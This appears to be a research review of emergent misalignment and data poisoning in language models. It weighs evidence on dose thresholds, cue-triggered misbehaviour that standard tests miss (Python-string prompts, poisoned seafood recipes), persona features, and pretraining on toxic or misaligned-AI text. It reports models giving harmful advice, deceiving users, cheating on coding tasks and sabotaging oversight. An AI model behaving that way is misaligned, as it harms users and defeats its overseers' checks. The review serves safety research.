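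The apparent threshold depends on the size of the test, as with a NOAEL. If the misalignment rate rises with the square of the share of bad data, reaching 20% when all the data are bad, then any share above zero causes some misalignment.

| Share of bad data | True misalignment rate | Chance that 44 answers show none | Chance that 800 answers show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.008% | over 99% | 94% |
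| 5% | 0.05% | 98% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 92% | 20% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 58% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | practically zero |

A researcher with 44 answers per model would probably report a threshold between 25% and 50%. With 800 answers from each of the same models, they would probably report a threshold of 10% or below.

The zeros in Ouyang and colleagues' tables are weaker evidence than they look. Their smallest rate above zero, 2.3%, equals one answer in 44, which suggests that each rate comes from about 44 answers. If so, a zero is consistent with a true rate of almost 7%. Ouyang and colleagues also generated the answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token instead of choosing at random among the likely ones. If a model would normally give a misaligned answer to some question one time in ten, a test at temperature 0 would probably never show it.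 As the share of bad data rises, the misaligned answer may eventually become the most probable one, and the measured rate then jumps, so a gradual change can look sudden. Testing at temperature 0 may help explain why Wang and colleagues found misalignment at 25% bad health advice and Ouyang and colleagues did not.

The 0.4% bound has a further weakness, because it treats the 800 answers as independent trials. Answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, so a hundredth answer about dinner guests adds less information than a first answer to a new question. The researchers behind *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore average the answers to each question before they test for significance. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that a clustered sample is worth:

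*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number per question, and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same question. With 800 answers, 100 per question and a modest correlation of 0.1, *n*ₑ is only 73, and the upper bound rises from 0.4% to about 4%. The lower figure is still correct for the eight questions themselves. The higher one is the better guide to how the model would answer other questions of the same kind.

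All 800 answers also come from one training run, and another seed can give a different result, as it did for some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models. Suppose a developer trains three models on the same mixture and all three are aligned. If *p* is the chance that a run produces a misaligned model, the chance of three aligned ones is (1 − *p*)³, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches 63%. Three aligned models therefore can't rule out that most runs would produce misaligned ones. With six aligned models, the upper bound on *p* at 95% confidence is 39%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 models.

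Epifano treats each training run as a single observation. Deleting a quarter of the bad medical advice changed the misalignment rate by −1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −5.4 to +2.0. Treating all 3,360 answers in each condition as independent would have narrowed the interval from 3.7 points either way to about 2.1.

### Abrupt or gradual onset

Better tests might still reveal a real threshold. The best evidence for a sudden change is Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek-V3.1 run, in which alignment fell sharply after the eighth training step. They measured alignment as an average score from 0 to 10, so the drop can't be an artefact of counting only the answers below some cut-off. For several other runs, they report only the last step before the difference became statistically significant. This is weaker evidence for an abrupt change, because even a steady decline becomes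 significant at some step.

Zhang and colleagues found a more gradual pattern. They compared misalignment with training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the answers in its training data. For most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the loss fell, so each halving of the loss would add about the same amount of misalignment. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, but found no run that learned the advice equally well while staying meaningfully better aligned.

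The two findings may be compatible. Loss often falls quickly over a few steps and then levels off, so misalignment could change smoothly with loss but suddenly when plotted against steps. This doesn't fully explain the DeepSeek run, in which the model had nearly finished learning to write insecure code before its alignment dropped. But a model's loss can keep falling as it gets better at predicting the insecure examples, even after its skill at writing insecure code has nearly stopped improving.

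Neither experiment varied the share of bad data, so an abrupt change over training steps does not imply a threshold in the share. Researchers who did vary it have found both abrupt and gradual changes. Clarke and colleagues needed a minimum number of poisoned examples to make a model answer in German, however much clean data they added. Hu and colleagues saw a more gradual rise in deception when they trained Llama on its own conversations with simulated therapy clients. Its deception rate was 27.9% when none of the clients held biased views and 30.5% when 10% did. The rate dipped to 28.8% at 20%, then rose to 33.5% at 50% and 36.5% at 100%.

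Training on a dataset repeatedly gives a model more chances to learn the bad examples without changing their share of the data. If misalignment depends on how thoroughly the model learns those examples, no share is safe in every training run.

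## Effects of low doses that standard tests miss

A model can answer ordinary questions well and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad part of its training data, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. There was an early sign of this in the original insecure-code experiment. After training on insecure code alone, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 20% on the standard questions but 65% when the questions looked like coding tasks. Testing with such prompts matters even more at low doses, because the rate on ordinary questions can be zero and a developer would see no reason to look further.

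### Poisoned fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues built a recipe dataset with one obvious cue, in which every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous and every other recipe was safe. A recipe for baked cod called for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisoned, then asked the models each of the eight standard questions in an ordinary and a sea-themed version. For GPT-4o at the 20% share, they report misalignment rates for three of the question pairs.

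| Ordinary question | Rate | Sea-themed version | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling bored on a road trip | 0% | Feeling bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| Making a quick buck | 0% | Making a quick buck in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Guests for a dinner party | 0% | Guests for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |

None of these questions was a request for a recipe, so the model had learned to do more than poison fish. It scored as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

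In both models, misalignment on the sea-themed questions rose with the share of poisoned recipes. The main text says that ordinary questions produced no misaligned answers at any share, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some at 10%. The counts are also small, since a rate of 1.4% is only one or two of the 100 answers per question. The team reports no control model trained on safe fish recipes, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from the sea-themed wording itself.

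### Insecure code and Python strings

The experiment that mixed insecure code with harmless chat gives stronger evidence because it covers the full range of insecure-code shares, including zero, with at least three training runs at each. The standard questions had revealed almost no misalignment in models trained on these mixtures. Dubiński and colleagues also asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, a harmless instruction that resembles the coding examples.

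| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, Python prompt | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, Python prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Most of the increase under the Python prompt happens before the share of insecure code reaches 20%. If the rate of misaligned answers is near zero without insecure code, a linear increase to 25.0% at a 90% share would put GPT-4o at 5.6% at a 20% share, a quarter of what the team found. The same models therefore seem to have a high threshold on ordinary questions and a supralinear curve, steepest at the lowest doses, on questions with a cue. The models still gave misaligned answers under the Python prompt at a 5% share, although the team shows that rate only in a graph.

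Misalignment also rose when the team placed a question inside the code of a web application, and rose less when a note said the user was a professional Python programmer. In another experiment, the team mixed bad computer security advice into the training data of the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. The cue that raised misalignment there was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner, which real users often make.

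Suppose that 1% of an assistant's users ask for a Python string, and that it gives misaligned answers at the rates GPT-4o showed at a 20% share. In a million conversations, those requests alone would produce about 2,200 misaligned answers. The eight standard questions would reveal none of them. Even a test of 800 prompts drawn at random from real use would include only about eight such requests, with roughly a one-in-six chance that none of them would get a misaligned answer.

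A feature shared by all the bad examples can confine misalignment to cued prompts, even without harmless data to dilute them. Saxena's training data contained no harmless examples, yet removing the instruction that had accompanied every bad example cut misalignment from baseline rates of 9.5–23.5% to almost nothing.

### Questions on which a middle dose is worst

The average misalignment rate under the Python prompt rises steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rates for individual questions do not. When a user offers to grant GPT-4o one wish, misalignment peaks at an intermediate share and then falls. On some other questions, it stays low and then jumps. To check whether the peaks were noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at the 20%, 50% and 90% shares, and the 95% confidence intervals at peak and trough did not overlap. However, testing eight questions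 made it more likely that at least one would show such a pattern by chance, so the peak for any particular question needs independent replication.

On the wish question, a moderate dose does worse than zero, and the highest doses do better than the moderate one but not better than zero. The curve is therefore non-monotonic but not hormetic, and the closest parallel in toxicology is an endocrine disruptor. If the pattern is real, a developer who removes only some of the insecure code could make the answers to such a question worse.

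The cause may be that when a very large share of the examples is harmful, too few harmless ones remain to make the cue stand out, as Clarke and colleagues proposed for their number lists. Another possibility is that models trained mostly on code answer the question with code.

### How a small dose might prime a model

The most popular explanation of emergent misalignment concerns the personas, or characters, that a model can imitate. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Training on insecure code strengthens any persona that would plausibly write such code, because this makes the training examples more probable. That persona has other habits too, so the model starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Some direct support comes from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini, in which the model sometimes called itself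 "AntiGPT" or mentioned a "bad boy persona" after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, told 80,000 Hours that a model trained to write bad code more easily takes on a generally bad character than one that is honest about everything else, because the second personality would be very strange and would hardly appear in pretraining text. He also describes the fine-tuned model as a mixture that sometimes answers as the old helpful persona and sometimes as a misaligned one.

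A toy calculation shows how this account could produce conditional misalignment at a low dose. Suppose the model chooses among three characters: one that is always helpful, one that is always bad, and one that is bad only when the context looks like code. Before fine-tuning, the always-bad character is 1/100 as likely as the helpful one, and the character that is bad only in code is 1/1,000 as likely as the helpful one. The helpful character writes insecure code 1% of the time, and the other two do so 50% of the time. In chat, the always-bad character gives good answers 50% of the time, and the other two do so 99% of the time.

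Each insecure example multiplies the odds of both bad characters, relative to the helpful one, by 50. After five insecure examples and nothing else, the odds are

always bad: 0.01 × 50⁵ ≈ 3,000,000 to 1

bad only in code: 0.001 × 50⁵ ≈ 300,000 to 1.

The always-bad character has the highest odds, so the model misbehaves everywhere. Adding 95 good chat answers reduces insecure code to 5% of the data. Each good answer multiplies the odds of the always-bad character by about 0.5, so 95 of them reduce its odds by a factor of about 10²⁸. The odds of the third character don't change, because it predicts good chat answers as well as the helpful one does. The resulting model behaves well in chat and badly in contexts that look like code.

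Fine-tuning doesn't actually calculate such odds, and a real example carries much less evidence than these do. But the calculation reproduces the main pattern in the mixing experiments. The number of bad examples matters more in it than their share, because no amount of good chat counts against the third character. The result also depends on the cue. A character that is bad only in some contexts has an advantage if 200 bad customer-support answers all came from one contractor with a distinctive style, but not if they are scattered at random among similar good ones. Dubiński and colleagues consider the contractor case realistic, since different teams and suppliers contribute post-training data in different formats.

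Experiments on activations support part of this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a model has a small set of persona-related directions before any harmful fine-tuning, and that bad data begins to act on them at the first training step. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced broad misalignment, and stronger additions produced more of it. In the same model, a fixed amount of bad data had a larger effect when it covered more topics, so a developer's 200 bad answers may do more harm if they cover many subjects.

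An early effect on such directions makes priming plausible, because a small dose could move the model partway towards a bad persona without changing its ordinary answers. But it doesn't show that a 2% dose moves the model far enough to matter.

### Changes inside the model at a 5% dose

Wang and colleagues looked for changes inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after training on bad data and that also changed the misalignment rate when the team used them to steer the model. The most effective one, the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were insecure code or bad health advice, even though the misalignment rate was still zero.

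Small open models show a similar gap. In an exploratory 2026 experiment, researchers trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights on medical advice and measured how far their activations moved from those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activations moved 28% as far as they did with all bad advice. With 10%, they moved 45% as far. Judge models detected little wrong with the answers until at least half the advice was bad. Some of the 28% is probably noise, because even two models trained on the same good advice would be a small distance apart.

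Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, fine-tuned a very small Qwen model on mixtures of harmful and harmless medical advice and compared its activations with those of the original model. A score based on this comparison perfectly separated contaminated models from clean ones at every share of harmful data from 1% to 20%, although harmful answers appeared only at 7.5% and above. The score did not react to harmless training on a legal persona or on random text.

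Parekh concludes that contamination below 7.5% can't be detected in a model's output, but the output test used only 30 prompts. Finding no harmful answers among 30 is consistent with a true rate of almost 10%. The internal signal can detect exposure, but it can't measure how much damage the exposure has done, because it barely changes with the dose. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.3 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.7 at 20%.

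The main objection to treating internal shifts as evidence of priming is that exposure can leave a trace without causing harm. Doctors can tell from cotinine in the blood that someone has inhaled tobacco smoke, but not that the person has lung disease. Antibodies are also a trace of exposure, and they often come with protection. A model that had become better at recognising bad advice might likewise show more activity in the features that represent such advice. An internal shift at a 5% dose is therefore compatible with protection, priming or no practical effect.

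Steering a model with the toxic persona feature causes misalignment, so the feature is more than a trace of exposure. Wang and colleagues also found it more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often than before. The feature gave a useful warning in this case, but internal measures don't always give an early one. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks several internal traits during training. According to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the signal from this method appears at about the same time as measurable misbehaviour.

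### Testing with reasoning on and off

Kaplan next tested whether an internal shift corresponds to a change in behaviour that the usual test had missed. The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason in writing before it answers or answer directly. Every training set had the same 6,000 medical questions, but a different share of them had harmful answers instead of correct ones. The set with only correct answers was the zero-dose control. Kaplan then tested whether the model would turn down chances to gain resources, access or influence that its task did not require. The table shows the change from the control in the percentage of aligned answers, in percentage points, and the percentage of new medical questions that the model answered with harmful advice.

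| Share of harmful answers | Change, reasoning on | Change, reasoning off | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model seems to tolerate 75% harmful data. With reasoning off, the same weights give much worse answers. Kaplan's internal readings, also taken with reasoning off, changed steadily with the dose. A few hundred tokens of reasoning masked most of the change. Meaningless filler text in place of reasoning seemed to mask about half as much, so the content of the reasoning can't explain the whole effect. Kaplan found no sign that the model was planning to deceive anyone, since its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. An operator who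 switches reasoning off to save money could still expose misbehaviour that the safety tests missed.

The evidence for harm at low doses is weaker. The 4.7-point drop at a 25% share is smaller than the 8 points the test could reliably detect. Kaplan also tested shares of 1%, 5% and 7.5% with reasoning on, and the changes were −1.5, −0.6 and 0.0 points, all within the range of chance. Those results show no protection either, although the control model already gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time and had little room to improve.

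The shape of Kaplan's curve also differs from the one under the Python prompt. With reasoning off, the measured drop at a 25% share was less than half the 10.7 points predicted by a straight line from zero to the full dose. In the insecure-code mixtures, the rate at a 20% share was four times what a straight line predicted. The persona account could explain this difference, because Kaplan's medical questions contained no cue to which of them would get a harmful answer, whereas insecure code looks quite unlike ordinary chat. The experiments also used different models and tests, so the cue may not be the whole reason.

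### Recovery after harmless training

A developer who discovers misalignment can try to train it away. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment rate to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, despite being unrelated to code. They call this recovery "emergent re-alignment", but it was incomplete. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and on a wider set of tests some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

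Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a cue could still trigger misalignment after further training on harmless data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless chat examples. After 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but under the Python prompt 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer under that prompt. The 0.41% amounts to about ten of 2,400 answers, 800 from each of three training runs, and the misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions. The effect is small but probably real, because the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 chat examples.

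The order of the data seems to make a large difference. A dataset of 6,000 insecure examples followed by 10,000 harmless ones is 37.5% insecure. When GPT-4o was trained on shuffled mixtures with 20% to 90% insecure code, its misalignment rate under the Python prompt was between 22% and 25%, more than fifty times the rate when the harmless examples came last. The comparison is rough, because the total amount of training may have differed. But it agrees with the advice of Wang and colleagues that developers should prioritize checking the data near the end of training. It also suggests that harmless data reduces misalignment much more when it comes after the insecure data than when the two are mixed.

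If the misalignment is confined to one subject, however, harmless data has to cover that subject. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 examples that were all appropriate in context, such as advice to researchers to keep and share their data. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. Their misalignment rate on privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%, while their rate on the eight standard questions stayed below 1%.

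The training data contained no bad examples, so removing them could not have prevented this. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help either. Adding as few as 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to about its original level, but to write them, a developer would first have to know that privacy is the problem.

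## Whether harmful data in pretraining makes later alignment easier

Harmful examples in fine-tuning can leave misalignment that later harmless training does not fully remove. But harmful text may help during pretraining, long before a model learns to act as an assistant. Two teams trained models from scratch and found that some models exposed to more harmful text behaved better after alignment training. These results are the closest evidence for hormesis in language models.

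The phrase "hormetic alignment" already has another meaning, unrelated to training data. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for limits on how often an AI repeats an action, on the assumption that a few repetitions help and many do harm.

### Toxic text from an internet forum

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data. To test whether they should, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They pretrained other copies on the same amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, and the researchers trained two models with different seeds at each percentage. The 10% mix contained roughly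 2 billion tokens of 4chan posts.

The team tested the models on 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, which contains harmless and abusive statements about minority groups, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, which contains unfinished texts that tend to draw out abuse. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each response from 0 to 100. With no further treatment, toxicity rose with the share of 4chan text up to 20%. On Toxigen, the clean model scored 41.4 and the 10% model scored 49.5.

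Toxic text had a similar effect on the very small models in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). Deleting the 3.4% of training sentences that were toxic or hateful made those models significantly less biased, and deleting the same number of harmless sentences didn't reduce bias as much. Both experiments therefore suggest that harmful data makes models worse at the end of pretraining, before any alignment training.

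The order reversed when Li and colleagues steered their models away from toxicity. They picked 30 of the model's 384 attention heads (the components that pass information between words) and shifted their activations while the model generated text. The table gives Toxigen scores and the loss (prediction error) on ordinary web text.

| Steering | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% 4chan |
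|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

At the medium and strong settings, steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's, so some of the 4chan model's advantage at those settings could come from heavier intervention. It is fairer to compare the models' toxicity at the same loss. On Toxigen, the 4chan model still does much better, because weak steering brought its toxicity to 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model only reached 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the trade-off is practically the same for both models. Medium steering brought the 4chan model to 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering brought the clean model to 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

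Few developers steer their models this way, so the results for ordinary post-training matter more. Li and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data. They also tried preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

| Share of 4chan text | Fine-tuning, Toxigen | Preference training, Toxigen | Preference training, Real Toxicity Prompts |
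|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The fine-tuning curve is nearly flat, and its dip of less than two points could easily be noise between training runs. After preference training, though, the score falls by 12 points on Toxigen and by almost 17 on Real Toxicity Prompts before rising again. The clean model scored 41.4 on Toxigen without any treatment, so preference training barely improved its score there.

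A simple instruction to be respectful also reduced toxicity more in the 4chan model. Its Toxigen score fell from 49.5 to 29.1, while the clean model's fell from 41.4 to 32.1.

The evidence that toxic text also helps against deliberate attacks is weak. Li and colleagues attacked their models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to make the model comply. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests with the clean model and 38.5% with the 10% model. A gap this large between two samples of 200 would arise by chance about one time in eight. Without steering, the attack succeeded on at least 80% of requests with both models.

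### How toxic text could help

Li and colleagues think that toxic text gives a model a cleaner internal representation of toxicity. A model has to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts must overlap. Steering against one concept then also disturbs its neighbours. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*,

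where *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length one. The product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so *E*ᵢ is 0 when a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as another.

Suppose a model has only two dimensions for three concepts: toxicity, ethnic minorities and cooking. If the three lines are evenly spaced, they lie 60 degrees apart and every concept has an entanglement of 0.5. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity then moves them 5 units along the direction for ethnic minorities. If toxic text was rare in the training data and the model placed those two directions only 20 degrees apart, the same push would move the activations 9.4 units along the direction for ethnic minorities. The model would become less abusive but lose much of its ability to discuss minorities.

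The team tested the idea in a tiny model with 4 dimensions and 12 features to represent. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement can't fall below √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)), which is 0.43 here. Three random processes generated the training sequences, and the team included less data from one than from the others. That process's features were more entangled than the rest, which had an average entanglement of about 0.8. As the process's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features fell towards that average.

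The evidence for this mechanism in OLMo-1B is modest. The team trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from each attention head's activations. The classifiers' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the 25% model than in the clean one, but the 25% model had more heads with high accuracy, and steering depends on the best heads. Of the 50 words or word fragments closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic in the 25% model, compared with 6 in the clean one.

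A cleaner representation doesn't explain why the benefit shrinks above 10%. In the tiny model, more data never made a feature more entangled, and OLMo-1B got better at recognising toxic statements at every higher dose. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that each extra dose makes the model more inclined to write abuse but also makes the abuse easier to suppress, and the second effect levels off sooner. The hormetic rat curve has the same form, with a harm that keeps growing and a protective effect that fades.

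### Documents about misaligned AI

*Alignment Pretraining* describes a similar reversal in larger models with a different kind of bad text. The team, led by Geodesic Research, pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic news articles, research papers and stories in which an AI deceives people, seeks power or avoids being shut down. The team trained other models on documents in which the AI behaves well in such situations.

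The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values instead of the developer's. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents. After post-training, the models answered with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

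| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Web text without discussion of AI | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Web text + misaligned AI throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Web text + misaligned AI in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Web text + misaligned AI at the very end only | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Web text + aligned AI throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |

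The model trained throughout on text about misaligned AI went from choosing the misaligned option 51% of the time to 27%, 14 points below the model trained on plain web text. It did better than that model with all four system prompts tested. On the 1,503 questions whose scenarios did not appear in any synthetic document, it chose the misaligned option 19% of the time, compared with 39%, so it had not simply memorised the scenarios.

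The rise from 45% to 51% before post-training is not very alarming, because both rates are close to the 50% that choosing between two options at random would produce. Neither model had much of a preference, and both scored 40% on the unseen scenarios. The late-exposure models scored 67% and 74%, so they clearly preferred the misaligned option, and post-training did not bring them down to the level of the plain web-text model.

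The team suggests that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues had proposed. This is harder to accept because post-training hardly targeted the behaviour in the test. Its safety examples came mostly from datasets about dangerous or toxic requests, not about deception or power-seeking. The misalignment rate of the model exposed throughout had also dropped sharply before post-training began, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while text about misaligned AI still made up 1% of the training data. The team could not explain the drop and found no obvious error in its set-up.

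Two models were trained on the same 500 million tokens of misaligned-AI documents in midtraining, but one had already been trained on 5 billion tokens of such documents in pretraining. That model ended midtraining at 51%, compared with 67% for the other, and ended post-training at 27%, compared with 47%. This looks like an adaptive response, in which an early dose weakens the effect of a later one. However, the comparison rests on one training run of each kind, and the order of the other training data also differed between the runs.

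Neither reversal was as large as the improvement from adding good text. Documents about aligned AI cut misalignment from 45% to 9% before post-training, and the model trained on them was still far better aligned than any other in the table afterwards. A developer that can afford to write billions of tokens about AI would therefore do better to describe the behaviour it wants than to add harmful text.

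### How the results fare on the tests for hormesis

To show hormesis, a study needs a matched control, several low doses, replication, an outcome chosen in advance and a check for harm elsewhere. Neither study has an adequately matched control. Li and colleagues kept the C4 text constant so that no model would lose clean data, but this meant the 10% model trained on about 2 billion more tokens than the clean one. They didn't train a model on C4 plus 2 billion tokens of polite forum conversation, so the benefit might come from informal dialogue rather than from the abuse. A cleaned web collection may contain little such dialogue.

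In *Alignment Pretraining*, the plain web-text model likewise received no extra synthetic documents. Stories about AI in difficult situations might help a model interpret the test questions however the AI in the stories behaves. The model trained without discussion of AI is not a good control either. Its blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including technical articles on machine learning and a news report about a university debate on military ethics. That model may have chosen fewer misaligned options because its training data contained less about evil AI or because it had learned little about what an AI is. Its answers to personality questions were closer to random than the other models' answers.

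Li and colleagues tested several doses, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* used a single dose of about 1% when the exposure lasted throughout training. After preference training, the models given each of the four doses from 5% to 20% did better than the clean models on both sets of prompts, which is hard to explain as one chance result. The comparisons all use the same pair of clean models, though, so if that pair happened to do badly, every dose would look good. Li and colleagues tested nothing below 5%, so the effect of a 1% or 2% share is unknown. No dose they tested left the treated model worse than the clean one, so their results don't show the upper half of a hormetic curve, where higher doses do harm.

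Replication is the weakest point in this evidence. Li and colleagues trained two models for each share of bad text, which is enough to notice a very unstable result but too few to estimate how much runs usually vary. Geodesic and its partners trained one model per condition, at a cost of about $35,000 each. Their error bars show how much the answers varied across eight versions of the prompt, not how much they would vary across training runs. The two studies partly support each other because both found a reversal, though they used different models, bad text and outcomes.

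Li and colleagues planned from the start to test whether toxic data would make models easier to align. But they chose the 10% model for their main comparison with other methods because it had the lowest toxicity after steering, and picking the best of several doses this way tends to exaggerate the benefit. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the team expected text about misaligned AI to make models worse and explained the improvement only after seeing it, so that result should be treated as a hypothesis to test in a new experiment.

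Both teams checked whether their models had lost abilities and found little loss. With equal amounts of training, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a 20% share (guessing gives 25%). The model exposed to misaligned AI throughout averaged 46% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the web-text model. Neither team checked whether a cue could bring the bad behaviour back. Given what Dubiński and colleagues found with Python strings, an obvious test would be to give the 10% model a prompt laid out like a 4chan thread.

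### When the exposure happens

In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about misaligned AI seemed to help when they appeared throughout training and did lasting harm when they appeared only near the end. Either timing or dose could explain this difference, because the exposure throughout training also involved eleven times as much text.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the timing more directly. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, mixing in material derived from harmful web pages from the start, from 20% or 60% of the way through, or never. Until this material was introduced, the models trained only on safe text. The team turned some of the harmful pages into passages that explain why an action is dangerous, and the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request.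 In one version of the experiment, they also marked harmful text with a special tag.

Immediately after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. With ordinary sampling, a start at 20% or 60% gave the safest models, and after further training on harmless mathematics problems, the 20% start did best. But a search method that discards any continuation likely to lead to the harmful tag worked best when the tags had been present from the beginning. Earlier starts also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart from the model's activations, which is consistent with the mechanism that Li and colleagues propose.

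The result is evidence against pretraining on only safe text, but not for leaving raw abuse in. The model that never received the new material missed the explanations and refusals as well as the harmful subject matter, and either could account for its poor score. Models that started receiving the material later also saw less of it in total, although safety did not rise steadily with the amount. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that earlier safety measures make models more robust. That is too simple, because models with a later start usually did better under ordinary sampling.

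Exposure to harmful text at the end of pretraining can also protect a model if the text includes corrections of the harm. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained model with a billion weights on different final sets of 500 million tokens. One set was ordinary web text. Another contained harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers, followed by critiques or revisions of those drafts. After identical fine-tuning, all copies refused harmful requests about equally often and scored within about a point of each other on other standard tests.

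The difference appeared only in the next stage. Preference training on ordinary, harmless data made every copy refuse fewer harmful requests, but the refusal rate fell 32.2 percentage points for the web-text copy and 24.0 for the safety-text copy. The gap was widest on a set of unsafe requests called XSTest, where the rates fell 51.9 and 35.7 points. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced the same pattern, and so did a second family of models.

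This is the best evidence that pretraining can create a resistance that tests of current behaviour don't reveal, since the two copies looked the same after fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues also varied more conditions than the other teams. Mathematics and general writing about values and AI rules gave little or no protection. The safety text had to come last, and its effect almost disappeared when the final batch was only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training.

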